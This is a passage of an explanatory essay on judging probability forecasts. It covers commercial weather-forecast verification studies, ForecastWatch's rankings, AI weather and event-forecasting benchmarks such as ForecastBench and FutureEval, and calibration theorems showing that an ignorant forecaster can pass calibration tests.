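Commercial forecasters also have to compete for customers. In *Verification of The Weather Channel Probability of Precipitation Forecasts*, Bickel and Kim (2008) scored about 169,000 forecasts for 42 American locations, made between November 2004 and January 2006. The Weather Channel did not archive its forecasts, so they saved them from its website every day. They started with 50 locations and dropped eight where the nearest suitable station was too far away or at a very different height.

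The Weather Channel's same-day forecasts were well calibrated between 40% and 90%, but not below 40%. When it gave a 20% chance of rain, its most common same-day forecast at 28% of the total, rain fell 5.5% of the time. Across all same-day forecasts, the average stated chance was 23%, and it rained 18% of the time. The gap was wider from April to September, at 26% against 18%.

Skill fell quickly at longer range. Same-day forecasts removed 36% of the baseline's error, three-day forecasts 16% and seven-day forecasts almost none. Eight-day forecasts were 12% worse than climatology. Some of this decline is unavoidable, but calibration need not decline, because a forecaster who knows less can give probabilities closer to the usual frequency of rain. The Weather Channel's nine-day forecasts instead ranged from 0% to 60%, while the frequency of rain after them ranged only from 12% to 32%. The company's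 human forecasters rarely adjusted forecasts beyond six days, so these probabilities came almost directly from its computers.

Bickel, Floehr and Kim (2011), in *Comparing NWS PoP Forecasts to Third-Party Providers*, repeated the exercise on almost 13 million forecasts made between November 2008 and October 2010. They added the National Weather Service and CustomWeather, which supplies forecasts to other businesses. The table gives the percentage of the baseline's error that each provider removed, first for October to March, then for April to September.

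| Days ahead | National Weather Service | The Weather Channel | CustomWeather |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 46.9 / 35.8 | 42.0 / 33.0 | 43.8 / 31.2 |
| 2 | 40.9 / 29.5 | 36.9 / 27.8 | 40.5 / 29.5 |
| 3 | 32.9 / 22.3 | 26.9 / 19.9 | 34.5 / 25.5 |
| 6 | not scored | 11.7 / 10.2 | 15.4 / 12.8 |
| 7 | not scored | 5.6 / 3.8 | −9.9 / −8.6 |
| 9 | not scored | −8.0 / −14.7 | −17.1 / −13.2 |

The free public service beat The Weather Channel in almost all of the study's 54 comparisons between the two, which cover nine regions, two seasons and three lead times. The Weather Channel's skill score is higher in four. (The paper's text counts three, but its regional results show four.) Three of the four are cool-season forecasts for the West. That is a little surprising, because the researchers collected all the forecasts at the same moment, and in the West The Weather Channel's next-day forecast period began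 three hours later than the public service's, which should have made its task harder.

CustomWeather is harder to compare with the other two because its forecasts covered 24 hours and theirs covered 12. It was also the only one of the three to state probabilities to the nearest percentage point. The extra precision was informative, since in most cases rain was more frequent after a forecast one point higher.

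None of the three was consistently well calibrated. When The Weather Channel gave a 70% chance of rain for the next day, it rained 84% of the time, more often than after its 80% forecasts. The Service's three-day forecasts for the warm season gave an average 16% chance of rain, and it rained 22% of the time. That gap may come partly from the scoring, since the Service generally did not display chances below 20% and Bickel and colleagues counted each blank as 0%.

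Forecast skill clearly did not decide which weather source had the largest audience. The Weather Channel's website was at that time the most popular online source of weather information in the United States, with over 41 million visitors a month, although its rain forecasts were mostly less skilful than the free ones from the National Weather Service. It did offer things the Service lacked, such as forecasts beyond the first few days and a 7 a.m. to 7 p.m. forecast period in every time zone.

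### Did customers want too much rain?

Meteorologists call the habit of overstating small chances of rain the wet bias. The popular explanation is that people blame the forecaster when they get soaked after a dry forecast but hardly notice when they carry an umbrella for nothing, so companies that sell forecasts benefit from exaggerating the chance of rain. If that is right, commercial incentives made the forecasts less calibrated even though anyone could have scored them.

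The evidence for this motive is thin. Bickel and Kim, who worked closely with a Weather Channel meteorologist, tentatively suggest a more mundane cause. The company's forecasters changed the description of the weather, for example from "partly cloudy" to "isolated thunder", rather than editing probabilities directly. An algorithm then made the smallest changes to the underlying numbers that fitted the new description. Any probability up to 29% counted as dry, so the software appears to have treated all the "dry" probabilities as nearly equivalent. This explanation fits the fact that the errors at low probabilities arose when humans edited the forecasts.

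Some other numbers also fit the commercial explanation poorly. A seller afraid of complaints from customers caught in the rain should avoid forecasting 0%, yet The Weather Channel did so in a quarter of its same-day forecasts. The bias also changed between the studies. In the first, next-day forecasts for the warm season overstated the chance of rain by 6.4 points on average. In the second, they overstated it by 0.6 points, and forecasts for three to seven days ahead understated it in both seasons. Customers' attitudes to unexpected rain are unlikely to have changed that much in four years. The average could still hide a wet bias at low probabilities, since The Weather Channel's 70% forecasts were too low and would partly cancel it out.

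By 2015–2018, forecasts of a low chance of rain seem to have been too low. ForecastWatch's *Analysis of One- to Five-Day-Out Global 24-Hour Temperature, Probability of Precipitation* (2020) gives results for five providers, all of which understated the chance of rain when they forecast 20%. Rain followed 37% of The Weather Channel's 20% forecasts. But the comparison counted rain over the full 24 hours, so if The Weather Channel's figure still covered only the daytime, some of the apparent error comes from rain that fell at night.

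The Weather Channel's longer-range forecasts almost never gave a 50% chance of rain, and there is better evidence of a commercial motive for this distortion than for the previous one. Among its eight-day forecasts in the first study, 4,082 gave 60%, 1,255 gave 40% and only 95 gave 50%. Bickel and colleagues report that this was intentional, because the company believed that users would take 50% to mean that the forecaster did not know. The belief is plausible, and some laboratory experiments find that people prefer confident advisers. But where it rains on about one day in five, a 50% forecast means that rain is about two and a half times as likely as usual. Bickel and Kim published their criticism in December 2008, and the gap at 50% was still there in the data that ran to October 2010.

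The wet bias harmed users who took the numbers literally. Suppose carrying an umbrella is a nuisance equivalent to losing 1 dollar, and getting soaked is equivalent to losing 10 dollars. Carrying one then makes sense when the chance of rain is above 10%. Over 100 days on which The Weather Channel said 20%, a person who followed this rule would have put up with 100 dollars' worth of nuisance to avoid 55 dollars' worth of soakings. Somebody who hates getting wet needs a lower threshold, and an unbiased probability lets them choose one.

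The error had only a small effect on the overall score. Correcting the 20% forecasts to 5.5% would have improved the same-day Brier score from 0.095 to about 0.089 and raised the skill score from 36% to about 40%. A buyer who looked only at the overall score could easily have missed a nearly fourfold error in the company's most common forecast.

### Who pays the scorekeeper?

ForecastWatch, a company that Eric Floehr founded in Ohio in 2003, saves forecasts every day for buyers, most of whom won't do this themselves. Floehr, one of the three researchers in the 2011 study, writes in Meteorological Technology International that every provider of any size verifies its own forecasts, but buyers can't compare the results because providers use different stations, periods and error measures.

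ForecastWatch sells its services to both forecast providers and forecast users, and the providers advertise its rankings. IBM (2021) announced that a ForecastWatch report it had commissioned found its subsidiary The Weather Company, which runs The Weather Channel's website, to be the world's most accurate provider for 2017–2020. The ForecastWatch report for 2015–2018, which overlaps that period by two years, put AccuWeather first for temperature, rain and wind speed. AccuWeather hosts that report on its own site.

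Similarly, The Weather Company (2025) announced that ForecastWatch had again named it the most accurate provider, this time for 2021–2024, and that it had held the position every year since 2017. The Weather Company commissioned the report, according to a footnote. But in *Analysis of 2024 One-to-Five Day Out Forecasts*, ForecastWatch named Microsoft the most accurate provider in the world for the third year running, with 79.51% against The Weather Channel's 79.23%. Foreca, a Finnish client of ForecastWatch, came third with 77.69% and advertised that it was in the global top three.

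Both 2025 rankings can be correct because they measure different things. Microsoft led on the average of five measures of temperature and rain, for forecasts up to five days ahead. The Weather Company led on the number of first places across 84 measures, for forecasts up to 14 days ahead. The Weather Company's *Forecast Watch 2024 Report Key Findings* (2025) lists 36 measures of temperature, 18 of precipitation, 16 of wind and 14 of cloud cover. ForecastWatch limited the search to providers that had forecast every category, out to 14 days, in all four years, which rules out newcomers and specialists.

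The Weather Company's claim to be "nearly 4 times more likely to be the most accurate" comes from this count of first places, so it does not mean that the company's errors are a quarter the size of its competitors'. A provider could beat its rival by a tenth of a degree on four measures and lose by two degrees on the fifth. It would then have four times as many first places but a larger average error.

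The measure behind AccuWeather's first place for rain probability in 2015–2018 is even weaker. For each of the eleven stated probabilities from 0% to 100%, ForecastWatch calculated the gap between that probability and how often it rained when it was forecast, then averaged the gaps. AccuWeather's average was 8.58 points and The Weather Channel's was 8.72. This gives a rarely used 100% the same weight as an everyday 20%, and it ignores discrimination. A provider that stated the usual frequency of rain every day, like forecaster X with its 30% for every supplier, would have beaten both.

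A company that commissions a report from ForecastWatch can influence which years, distances and measures the report covers, and has little reason to publicise a report in which a competitor does better. This doesn't suggest that ForecastWatch falsifies its numbers.

ForecastWatch announced a more public system on 3 August 2026, with awards for the most accurate provider in each market, region, measure and forecast distance. It published the method and the full ranking in each category. Each provider gets a score out of 100, on a scale fixed by how providers performed between 2021 and 2024. An error of zero scores 100, an error that only the best 5% of past results matched scores 92, the median error scores 72, and an error worse than 90% of past results scores 40. Because the scale is fixed, a rising score means smaller errors. If ForecastWatch recalculated the scale every year, a provider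 could improve and still lose points because its rivals had improved more.

Floehr also explains why ForecastWatch stopped combining measures by averaging each provider's ranks. When the company tested that method on past data, it found that in about 44% of the combined categories, the winner had a lower accuracy score than a provider ranked below it. It now averages the scores themselves.

The new scale does not show buyers whether a provider does better than persistence, the free baseline forecast that tomorrow will be like today. ForecastWatch first tried scoring providers against persistence, but abandoned that approach partly because persistence beat real providers on some measures, particularly wind. A score of 72 now means that a provider is typical of the industry. ForecastWatch also does not say in its published method who pays for the awards.

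### AI weather models under the same rules

Many AI models now forecast the weather, and meteorologists can judge them by the same methods. In August 2025, the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), an intergovernmental body that runs one of the leading global models, started a public competition called the AI Weather Quest. Every week, teams submit forecasts of temperature, air pressure and precipitation for three and four weeks ahead. ECMWF compares the forecasts with the weather that follows and updates the rankings every Friday.

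At that distance nobody can forecast a particular day, so the teams forecast a weekly value in terms of five ranges that are normally equally likely. The ranked probability score extends the Brier score to this case. It adds up the forecast's probabilities from the lowest range to the highest, does the same for the outcome, and sums the squared gaps between the two running totals. Suppose a team gives the five ranges 10%, 15%, 20%, 25% and 30%, and the week falls in the warmest one. The running totals before the last range are 10%, 25%, 45% and 70%, and the outcome's totals are all zero, so the score is

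$$0.10^2+0.25^2+0.45^2+0.70^2 = 0.765.$$

The baseline, which gives each range a 20% chance, scores 1.20, so the team's error was 36% lower. If the week had fallen in the middle range, the team would have scored 0.465, worse than the baseline's 0.40.

*The AI Weather Quest* (Talib, Loegel and colleagues, 2026) reports on the first six months of the competition, in which 42 teams entered 74 models. The best, MicroDuet, significantly outperformed ECMWF's conventional physics-based model on all three variables at both forecast distances. MicroDuet works by correcting the physics model's output, so it cannot replace that model. The best systems that relied only on past data showed limited significant gains over the physics model, except on precipitation.

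Five models beat the baseline at both distances in the first 13 weeks, and seven did in the next 13. Talib and colleagues took this increase and the better scores of lower-ranked teams as a sign that teams were improving their systems. ECMWF later reported in *Advisory Board Meeting #1 Summary of results* (2026) that much of the growth in the number of skilful models came from newcomers, while the number of established models with positive skill stayed fairly stable.

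The team behind MicroDuet led the first two periods, but ECMWF's *Awards Webinars* lists three other teams as the top scorers for March to May 2026. Each period has only 13 weekly forecasts, so some of these changes in ranking could be due to chance.

ECMWF also both scores the entries and competes, since one of the leading teams uses ECMWF's own AI system. It does the scoring internally, against its own reconstruction of the weather from observations and a model. To compensate, it publishes the scoring scripts and the submitted forecasts, but some participants still reported difficulty reproducing the official evaluation data.

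On 4 December 2026, ECMWF announced an experimental AI model for forecasts up to six weeks ahead. *AIFS-SUBS* (2026) reports that the model matches the skill of the physics-based system in weeks two to six, with markedly smaller systematic errors. The model also predicts the cloud patterns of the Madden–Julian Oscillation, a slow pulse of tropical storms, about eight days further ahead.

A year of live forecasts was too short to test this model properly, even with new weather every day, because much of the skill in forecasting this far ahead comes from events that happen only a few times a year, such as sudden warmings high above the Arctic. ECMWF therefore left 2007 to 2011 out of the training data and tested the model on those years. This kind of backtest is safer for a weather model than for a language model, because ECMWF knows exactly which years of weather records the model learned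 from.

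## How well do AI forecasters score now?

Customers often ask AI language models about events that instruments don't record, such as elections and product launches. Two public scoreboards, ForecastBench and FutureEval, compare AI systems with skilled people on such questions, scoring the answers once the outcomes are known. The best AI systems scored clearly worse than the people in 2024 and about the same by the summer of 2026.

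### ForecastBench and the claim of parity

Each ForecastBench round has 250 market questions and 250 dataset questions. The market questions come from four platforms (Manifold, Metaculus, Polymarket and the RAND Forecasting Initiative) where people are already forecasting or betting on them. Bastani and colleagues list one from September 2025 that asks whether a human will set foot on Mars by 2030. A typical dataset question asks whether the monthly number of protests in Niger will rise by at least 10% by a given date. Entrants give one probability for a market question and up to eight for a dataset question, for dates from a week to ten years ahead.

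Each round has new questions, so an entrant could score well by joining in an easy month. ForecastBench corrects for this by estimating how hard each question was. For a market question, it uses the Brier score of the market's price on the day the forecasts were due. If the price was 80% and the event happened, the market scored 0.04. An entrant who said 90% scored 0.01, so the adjusted score is the difference, −0.03. A negative score means the entrant beat the market. Dataset questions have no price, so ForecastBench estimates their difficulty from how entrants did on them. It gives the two kinds of question equal weight. It converts the results to the Brier Index, on which 100 is perfect and always saying 50% earns about 50.

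*ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2025) compared 17 language models with the median forecast of a group of superforecasters, who answered one set of questions in July 2024. The superforecaster median beat the best model, and the difference was statistically significant (p < 0.001). Strong models of the time, such as GPT-4 Turbo, did only about as well as the median forecast from a survey of people with little or no forecasting experience.

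Two years later, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. The leading system, from Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information, collects forecasts from several models and has another model weigh their reasoning before it gives a probability.

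Cassi's p-value was 0.41. If Cassi and the superforecasters were equally accurate, the superforecasters would still finish at least this far ahead by chance about 41% of the time. Two submissions from xAI had p-values of 0.16 and 0.15, and one from Google DeepMind had 0.14. These are weaker evidence of parity, because a system slightly worse than the superforecasters could easily produce them too. The institute notes that the confidence intervals overlap substantially and that the results fit parity better than AI superiority.

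AI systems had matched the superforecasters on dataset questions by May 2026. By July, 17 submissions ranked above them on a preliminary board, which covers only dataset questions and typically admits entrants after about ten days. That board can change quickly. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* points out that four Google DeepMind models stood above the superforecasters in March and only one still did in April. (Good Judgment is a company that sells superforecasters' predictions.)

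The result on market questions was more surprising, since many of them concern one-off events with little data behind them. Cassi's system again ranked above the superforecasters, as did an anonymous entry. No AI system had done this on market questions before.

### FutureEval and the Metaculus Cup

The forecasting platform Metaculus runs the other scoreboard. Its *FutureEval* (2026) describes a leaderboard of models that all receive the same instructions, tournaments for bots built by outside developers, and human baselines. In the most direct comparison, a team of ten bots competes against ten paid professional forecasters chosen for their records on the platform.

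Metaculus chooses the bot team based on the bots' results on other questions in the same tournament, so luck on the questions shared with the professionals doesn't determine which bots get in. In spring 2026 the two teams shared 99 questions, such as how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. The professionals had three days for each question and could read each other's forecasts and comments. The bots answered in the last hour and a half of that period and could not see what the professionals had said.

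For yes-or-no questions, each team's forecast is the median of its members' forecasts. The bots' score on a question is

$$100 \times \ln\left(\frac{\text{bots' probability for what happened}}{\text{professionals' probability for what happened}}\right).$$

If the bots gave 60% to the actual outcome and the professionals gave 70%, the bots score −15.4. A score of zero means the teams did equally well. The results in the table come from Wilson (2026), *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*. The last column shows each average score as the typical gap between the two teams' probabilities.

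| Tournament | Bots' average score per question | Bots' probability for the actual outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 | 11% below the professionals' |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 | 9% below |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 | 16% below |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.03 | 18% below |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 1% below |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 0.3% below |

The professionals' lead was statistically significant in three of the first four tournaments and in neither of the last two. In the summer of 2026, the gap was 0.26 points with a p-value of 0.935, which implies a margin of error of roughly 6 points either way. Either team could therefore be ahead by an amount that matters to a buyer. Even a 6-point lead for the professionals would be less than a third of their lead a year earlier.

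The near-tie applies only to the best bots. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, about as badly as the top ten did in 2024. Individual professionals also still did better than individual bots in the summer, taking the first four places and six of the top ten, down from nine in the spring.

AI systems have done better in the Metaculus Cup, a contest open to people and bots. In the spring 2026 Cup, humans took the first two places and a system from the company Preseen came third. De Neufville reported in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) that on 20 August, while the summer Cup was still running, a bot was in first place, humans were second and third, and AI systems held five of the top ten places. The Cup is a weak test of skill, however. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, it has only about fifty questions a season, and the perfect forecaster in the Metaculus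 simulation sometimes lost to a worse one over that many questions.

A large field can also make a placing look better than it is. *AI Forecasting in 2026* reports that a bot running Claude Sonnet 4.5 came 33rd of 1,130 entrants in the spring Cup, in the top 3%. But only 54 entrants had forecast more than three-quarters of the questions, and the bot was also 33rd among them, in the lower half. De Neufville compares the Cup results to exhibition matches. He works with Preseen, so he has an interest in AI doing well, but a year earlier he wrote that AI could not compete with the best human forecasters.

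### A human score from 2024

The superforecasters' forecasts on ForecastBench date from a single session on 21 July 2024. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the institute is comparing old forecasts, by people who worked largely alone and hardly updated them, with AI systems that keep improving. According to Good Judgment, about eight superforecasters answered each question, while even its most basic projects use at least 16 and combine their forecasts more carefully. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in this argument, but the institute accepts much of it and cautions that the statistical link between the 2024 and 2026 questions grows less reliable with time.

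It is less clear that the old session favours AI. Adjusted scores on market questions measure how far an entrant beat the market, so the comparison is fair if the markets of 2024 were as hard to beat as those of 2026. If traders now use better AI models, the newer markets are probably harder to beat, in which case the method understates how good the AI systems are. Dominus found that the superforecasters had not simply received a favourable mix of questions. Correcting for the mix would improve their score by 0.0006, which is small compared with their lead of 0.0173 over the market.

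People also disagree about whether the human baseline was too weak or too strong. A reader of the article by Bastani and colleagues complained that the benchmark compares a single model with a crowd's median forecast, which is usually more accurate than the forecasts of individual members. That complaint applies less to a system like Cassi's, which combines several models.

FutureEval avoids most of these problems because both teams answer the same questions in the same week, and the professionals can discuss them. In July 2026, Good Judgment cited Metaculus' contests as evidence that professionals still led AI "by a large margin". That was true in 2025, but the margin in the spring 2026 tournament was only 1.25 points.

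Question difficulty also affects the published ForecastBench numbers. Before converting scores to the Brier Index, ForecastBench adds the average difficulty of all its market questions to every entrant's adjusted score. The questions got harder on average during 2026, so the superforecasters' index on market questions fell from 80.3 in April to 75.6 in August, although their forecasts had not changed. This doesn't affect the ranking, but it changes the ratios between entrants' errors. Good Judgment calculated from the April figures that the best AI's error was about 50% larger than the superforecasters'. With the August questions, the same gap in adjusted scores would make the AI's error only about 33% larger.

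The institute promised a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026 but does not appear to have published any results from it by early December.

### What copying the market price earns

ForecastBench shows entrants the market price for every market question, taken ten days before the forecasts were due. The superforecasters saw it too, and one wrote that a price of 36% was "about right". An entrant can therefore get a respectable score by copying the price, and Dominus calculated what that score would be.

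An entrant who submitted the market price from the due date would have an adjusted score of zero, because scores are adjusted against that price. In August 2026, an adjusted score of zero equalled 72.26 on the Brier Index. The price that ForecastBench shows is older and slightly less accurate. Over 3,175 resolved questions, it had a Brier score of 0.0843, against 0.0767 for the due-date price, so an entrant who copied it would score 70.93 on the index.

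| Entrant | Brier Index on market questions |
|---|---|
| ForecastBench's own baseline models, without the price | 51.5 |
| The same models with the price | 68.1 |
| Copying the price shown | 70.93 |
| Copying the price on the due date | 72.26 |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
| Cassi | 76.6 |

The baseline models did hardly better than a coin toss without the price, and when shown the price, they still did worse than if they had copied it. Of the 273 leaderboard entries, 204 scored no better than copying the price.

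Dominus also tested each of 527 entries against the market price. After a correction for multiple tests, 442 were significantly worse and none was significantly better. Before the correction, Cassi and the superforecasters were significantly better, by 0.022 and 0.017. Chance alone would produce about two such results if the roughly 90 entries that were not clearly worse than the market had all exactly matched it.

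Dominus argues that these two should be considered separately because other people had singled them out before the analysis. The argument is more convincing for the superforecasters, whom the institute chose as its standard before anybody had scored their forecasts. The institute singled out Cassi after seeing it at the top of the leaderboard, and Dominus's test reuses many of the same outcomes.

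Dominus describes the 442 entries as worse than the price they were shown, but the test uses adjusted scores, which compare entrants with the newer price from the due date. An entrant who copied the old price could therefore be among the 442. Outside teams could do better than copying the old price, because they receive the questions 24 hours before the deadline and can look up the latest price.

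The number of entrants that copy market prices is unclear. The benchmark's managers found that GPT-4.5 submitted the exact market price on 26 of 122 questions and that its forecasts had a 0.994 correlation with market prices. Copying is the obvious explanation. One anonymous entry among the top 30 was within half a percentage point of the market on 67% of questions. This is weaker evidence of copying because half of ForecastBench's market questions have prices within 5 points of 0% or 100%, where independent forecasters would often agree anyway.

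Copying the market price is reasonable when a question has a market, though a customer could read the price for free. The manufacturer with 100 suppliers has no such market, so it needs to know how well AI systems forecast without one.

*Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* introduces FABench, a backtest of 287 questions posed as of 1 July 2026. AI agents can search for pages published before that date, but prediction-market sites are blocked. On the 54 questions with a matching Polymarket contract, six of the eight models scored between 1.8 points below and 2.7 points above the market on the Brier Index. Without research, all eight scored below the market. Agents apparently do not need the market's price to reach its level, since they can gather much of the same public information themselves. Some later information may leak into a backtest, but most of the improvement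 from research remained when agents could search only pages saved before 1 July.

Many of these markets were small, however. FABench took 33 of its questions from Polymarket, and their median trading volume was only about $10,400. ForecastBench selects more active markets, which are probably harder to match.

Good Judgment describes a Financial Times test that compared an AI system's forecasts of US interest-rate decisions since November 2024 with superforecasters' forecasts and prices in a heavily traded market. The AI matched the market, and its explanations show that it relied heavily on market prices. The superforecasters beat the market, partly because they were surer than traders that the Federal Reserve would cut rates in September 2025. The Federal Reserve normally decides on rates eight times a year, so the test covers little more than a dozen decisions.

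A newer comparison, Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026), gives the superforecasters a Brier score of 0.086 on 16 races in the November 2026 US elections, against 0.101 for Polymarket's prices on the day before the vote. One race was still undecided, but the superforecasters would have led either way. About four-fifths of that lead comes from Iowa, Ohio, Michigan and Kansas. In all four, the superforecasters gave the Democrat a better chance than Polymarket did, and the Democrat won. If the same national mood decided all four races, they should count as something closer to one good forecast than four.

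### Which questions fill the scoreboards?

Good Judgment also objects to the questions. The institute values market questions as a test of judgment about new situations, but one of its examples is whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, which can be answered from a climate database. Good Judgment's clients usually ask about situations with little data and often want a range of possible outcomes with reasons. ForecastBench has only yes-or-no questions so far, although the institute plans to add questions about ranges of numbers. FutureEval's questions are more varied. In spring 2026, 31% were numeric and 13% were multiple choice, but all of them resolved within months.

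The superforecasters' record on ForecastBench consists of 521 resolved dataset questions and 57 resolved market questions. Each group counts for half of the overall score, so one market question has about as much influence as nine dataset questions. A few surprising outcomes among the 57 market questions could noticeably change the human score that AI forecasters are compared with.

Half of the questions in ForecastBench's original bank came from data on armed conflict, but these questions made up a smaller share of the rounds because Karger and colleagues sampled equally from each source. In FABench, 142 of the 287 questions are about finance or the economy.

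A system's average score can be a poor guide to its performance on any one topic. In FABench, the average Brier Index across models was 63.2 on health, 49.8 on weather and 49.1 on culture. Always forecasting 50%, which takes no knowledge, would have scored 50, slightly better than the average score on weather and culture. On 28 questions, no model beat the 50% forecast. One of these questions was about a film's opening box office. Every published estimate was too high, and the agents that found those estimates repeated the mistake.

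Differences between topics can also exceed differences between models. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026) tested six models on resolved Polymarket questions with no search tools or other help. The four Claude models had overall Brier scores between 0.183 and 0.192, only 0.024 to 0.033 better than a baseline forecast of the usual frequency, which is an 11% to 15% reduction in error. Scores varied much more between topics within a single model. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 0.102 on geopolitics and 0.205 on sports, while the newer Opus 4.6 scored 0.229 on geopolitics, its worst topic. There were only 34 geopolitical questions, so part of that reversal may be luck. These models are older than the ones in FABench.

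### Similar accuracy, different calibration

ForecastBench and FutureEval both rank entrants by accuracy, which combines calibration and discrimination in one number. A customer acting on a 30% forecast needs a separate measure of calibration.

FABench measures calibration error, the average gap between stated probabilities and observed frequencies across ten equal bands, giving more weight to bands with more forecasts. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra were almost equally accurate, with Brier Indexes of 57.5 and 58.4. But Opus's calibration error was 0.110, an average gap of 11 percentage points, while Astra's was 0.058, or about 6 points.

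Even 6 points probably overstates Astra's error. The 287 questions are split into ten bands of about 29, so the observed frequencies will differ from the true chances by luck. On a test this small, a perfectly calibrated forecaster of similar accuracy would show an error of roughly 5 or 6 points, about the same as Astra's and well below Opus's.

A rough calculation suggests that Opus's slightly worse Brier score, 0.181 against Astra's 0.173, comes from its much poorer calibration. If each model's calibration gaps were the same size in every band, they would add 0.012 to Opus's score and 0.003 to Astra's, which is slightly more than enough to account for the whole difference. On these assumptions, Opus separated likely events from unlikely ones about as well as Astra did, but gave them less accurate probabilities. Forecaster Z had the same fault when it rated the manufacturer's suppliers,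 and a customer with enough resolved forecasts could correct Opus's probabilities in the same way.

Research also affects accuracy and calibration differently. Searching improved accuracy for all eight models and calibration for seven. The exception was Qwen3.6-35B, a small model with freely available weights, whose forecasts became slightly more accurate while its calibration error rose from 0.125 to 0.139. Opus read less than one page per question, and the models that read the most gained the most accuracy. The amount of research a provider pays for can therefore change a customer's results even when the model stays the same.

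## Can a forecaster earn a good score without good judgment?

A buyer can score forecasts correctly and still learn little about the forecaster's judgment, because some good scores are easy to earn without any judgment. Forecaster X, for example, was perfectly calibrated after giving every supplier the same 30% chance of being late. X did at least know what share of deliveries would be late overall, but in 1998 Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved that a forecaster can be calibrated without knowing even that.

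### How to be calibrated while knowing nothing

The usual definition of calibration for a sequence of forecasts comes from the statistician Philip Dawid, whose 1982 paper is quoted in *Calibration* (Foster and Vohra, 2011). A rain forecaster is well calibrated if, over a long run of forecasts, it rains on about 30% of the days when the stated chance was close to 30%, and likewise for every other value. This check uses only the forecasts and the outcomes, so it doesn't test how the forecaster arrived at the numbers.

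No fixed rule for turning past weather into forecasts can pass this check on every sequence of weather. An opponent who controls the weather and knows the rule can make it rain whenever the forecast is below 50% and keep it dry otherwise, so every forecast is wrong by at least 50 points. *A game-theoretic version of Oakes' example for randomized forecasting* (2008) credits this kind of argument to Oakes. The forecaster can avoid this by choosing forecasts partly at random, because the opponent must then choose the weather without knowing which forecast will come up.

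Hart (2022), in *Calibrated Forecasts*, writes out a short proof that this works:

1. Suppose the forecaster knew how the opponent chooses the weather, including any dice the opponent rolls. The forecaster could then work out each day's chance of rain and state it to the nearest 10%. Over enough days, it would rain on roughly 70% of the days with a 70% forecast, and so on.
2. Fix the number of days and the list of permitted forecasts. The forecaster and the opponent are now playing a game with a finite number of strategies.
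3. Apply John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928. In a finite game with randomised strategies, a player who has a good reply to each of the opponent's strategies also has a single strategy that works against all of them.

The forecaster can therefore keep the calibration error low whatever the weather. Hart shows that *N*³ forecasts are enough to guarantee an expected error of at most 1/*N*, so 1,000 forecasts guarantee at most 10 percentage points and 8,000 guarantee at most 5.

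The minimax proof shows that such a strategy exists but does not construct it, though simple versions are known. Suppose a service knows nothing about the manufacturer's suppliers. Of the deliveries it rated at 30%, 10 more were late than that rating implied, and of those it rated at 40%, 10 fewer were. For the next delivery, the service tosses a fair coin to choose between 30% and 40%.

If the delivery is late, a 30% forecast adds 0.7 to the excess and a 40% forecast takes 0.6 off the shortfall. If it is on time, a 30% forecast takes 0.3 off the excess and a 40% forecast adds 0.4 to the shortfall. Either way, the total error grows by 0.05 per forecast on average, so the calibration error settles at no more than about 5 points, half the distance between the two forecasts, even if the service knows nothing about the supplier.

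A buyer can't solve the problem by adding more checks, such as testing calibration separately on even-numbered days or on days that follow rain. Foster and Vohra describe a later proof that a randomising forecaster can eventually pass every check on a list of this kind, even an infinite list that includes every check a computer could carry out.

The guaranteed calibration error shrinks more slowly than an honest forecaster's can. If a forecaster honestly says 50% about fair coin tosses, the calibration error shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of tosses. *Efficient Sequential Calibration with $O(T^{2/3-\epsilon})$ Error Bound* (2026) reports that no method can guarantee a decline this fast on every sequence. The difference is too small, and depends too much on a sequence chosen to defeat the forecaster, for a buyer to use it to detect an ignorant service.

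### Which tests can expose an ignorant forecaster?

Sandroni (2003), in *The reproducible properties of correct forecasts*, extended the result from calibration to a broad class of tests. The theorem covers any pass-or-fail test that ends after a set number of forecasts and uses only one forecaster's forecasts and the outcomes. If someone who states the true probabilities passes such a test at least 95% of the time, whatever those probabilities are, a forecaster who knows nothing can also pass at least 95% of the time on every possible sequence of outcomes.

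An ignorant forecaster can pass the test because the tester has promised to pass true experts in every possible world. Any way of choosing outcomes that might catch the ignorant forecaster is itself a possible world, and a forecaster who stated its probabilities would pass. The minimax theorem then implies that a single strategy works in all of these worlds. The theorem assumes that the forecaster knows the test, but secrecy helps little, because if the tester picks secretly from several such tests, the forecaster can treat the choice as one combined test.

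A buyer who promises to accept any service that passes a calibration test can therefore be fooled this way. Economists and computer scientists have found several ways to avoid this problem, each of which drops one of the theorem's assumptions.

*Testing Multiple Forecasters* (Feinberg and Stewart, 2008) checks each expert's calibration separately for each combination of forecasts. Suppose one service gives a 30% chance of lateness and another gives 60% for the same 200 deliveries. The late rate can't match both, so at least one service must fail. A true expert passes whatever the others do. *Comparative Testing of Experts* (Al-Najjar and Weinstein, 2008) also gives a test that identifies which of two experts is informed.

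These results hold only if one of the experts knows the true probabilities. Foster and Vohra report a proof that when no forecaster is informed, all of them can produce false forecasts that pass a comparative test designed to select an informed one. A buyer who compares ten services can learn which did best, but cannot conclude that any of them is an expert.

Proper scores such as the Brier score rank forecasters correctly on average, but Foster and Vohra point out that they can't show whether a single forecaster is good. The best achievable score depends on how uncertain the events are, which the buyer doesn't know. X's 0.21 is as good as possible if every supplier truly has a 30% chance of being late, but poor if someone could have identified which suppliers were more likely to be late. The buyer can compare a forecaster's score with that of a baseline forecast, and the coin-tossing service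 has no reliable way to beat a good baseline.

However, it can beat a badly calibrated one. Hart mentions "calibeating", a technique that lets a forecaster beat any other forecaster's Brier score by the amount of that forecaster's calibration error. The manufacturer could similarly improve on forecaster Z by correcting Z's overconfident probabilities. A service that sees the baseline first could make the same correction gradually, without knowing anything about suppliers. Buyers should therefore correct a baseline's calibration before using it to judge skill.

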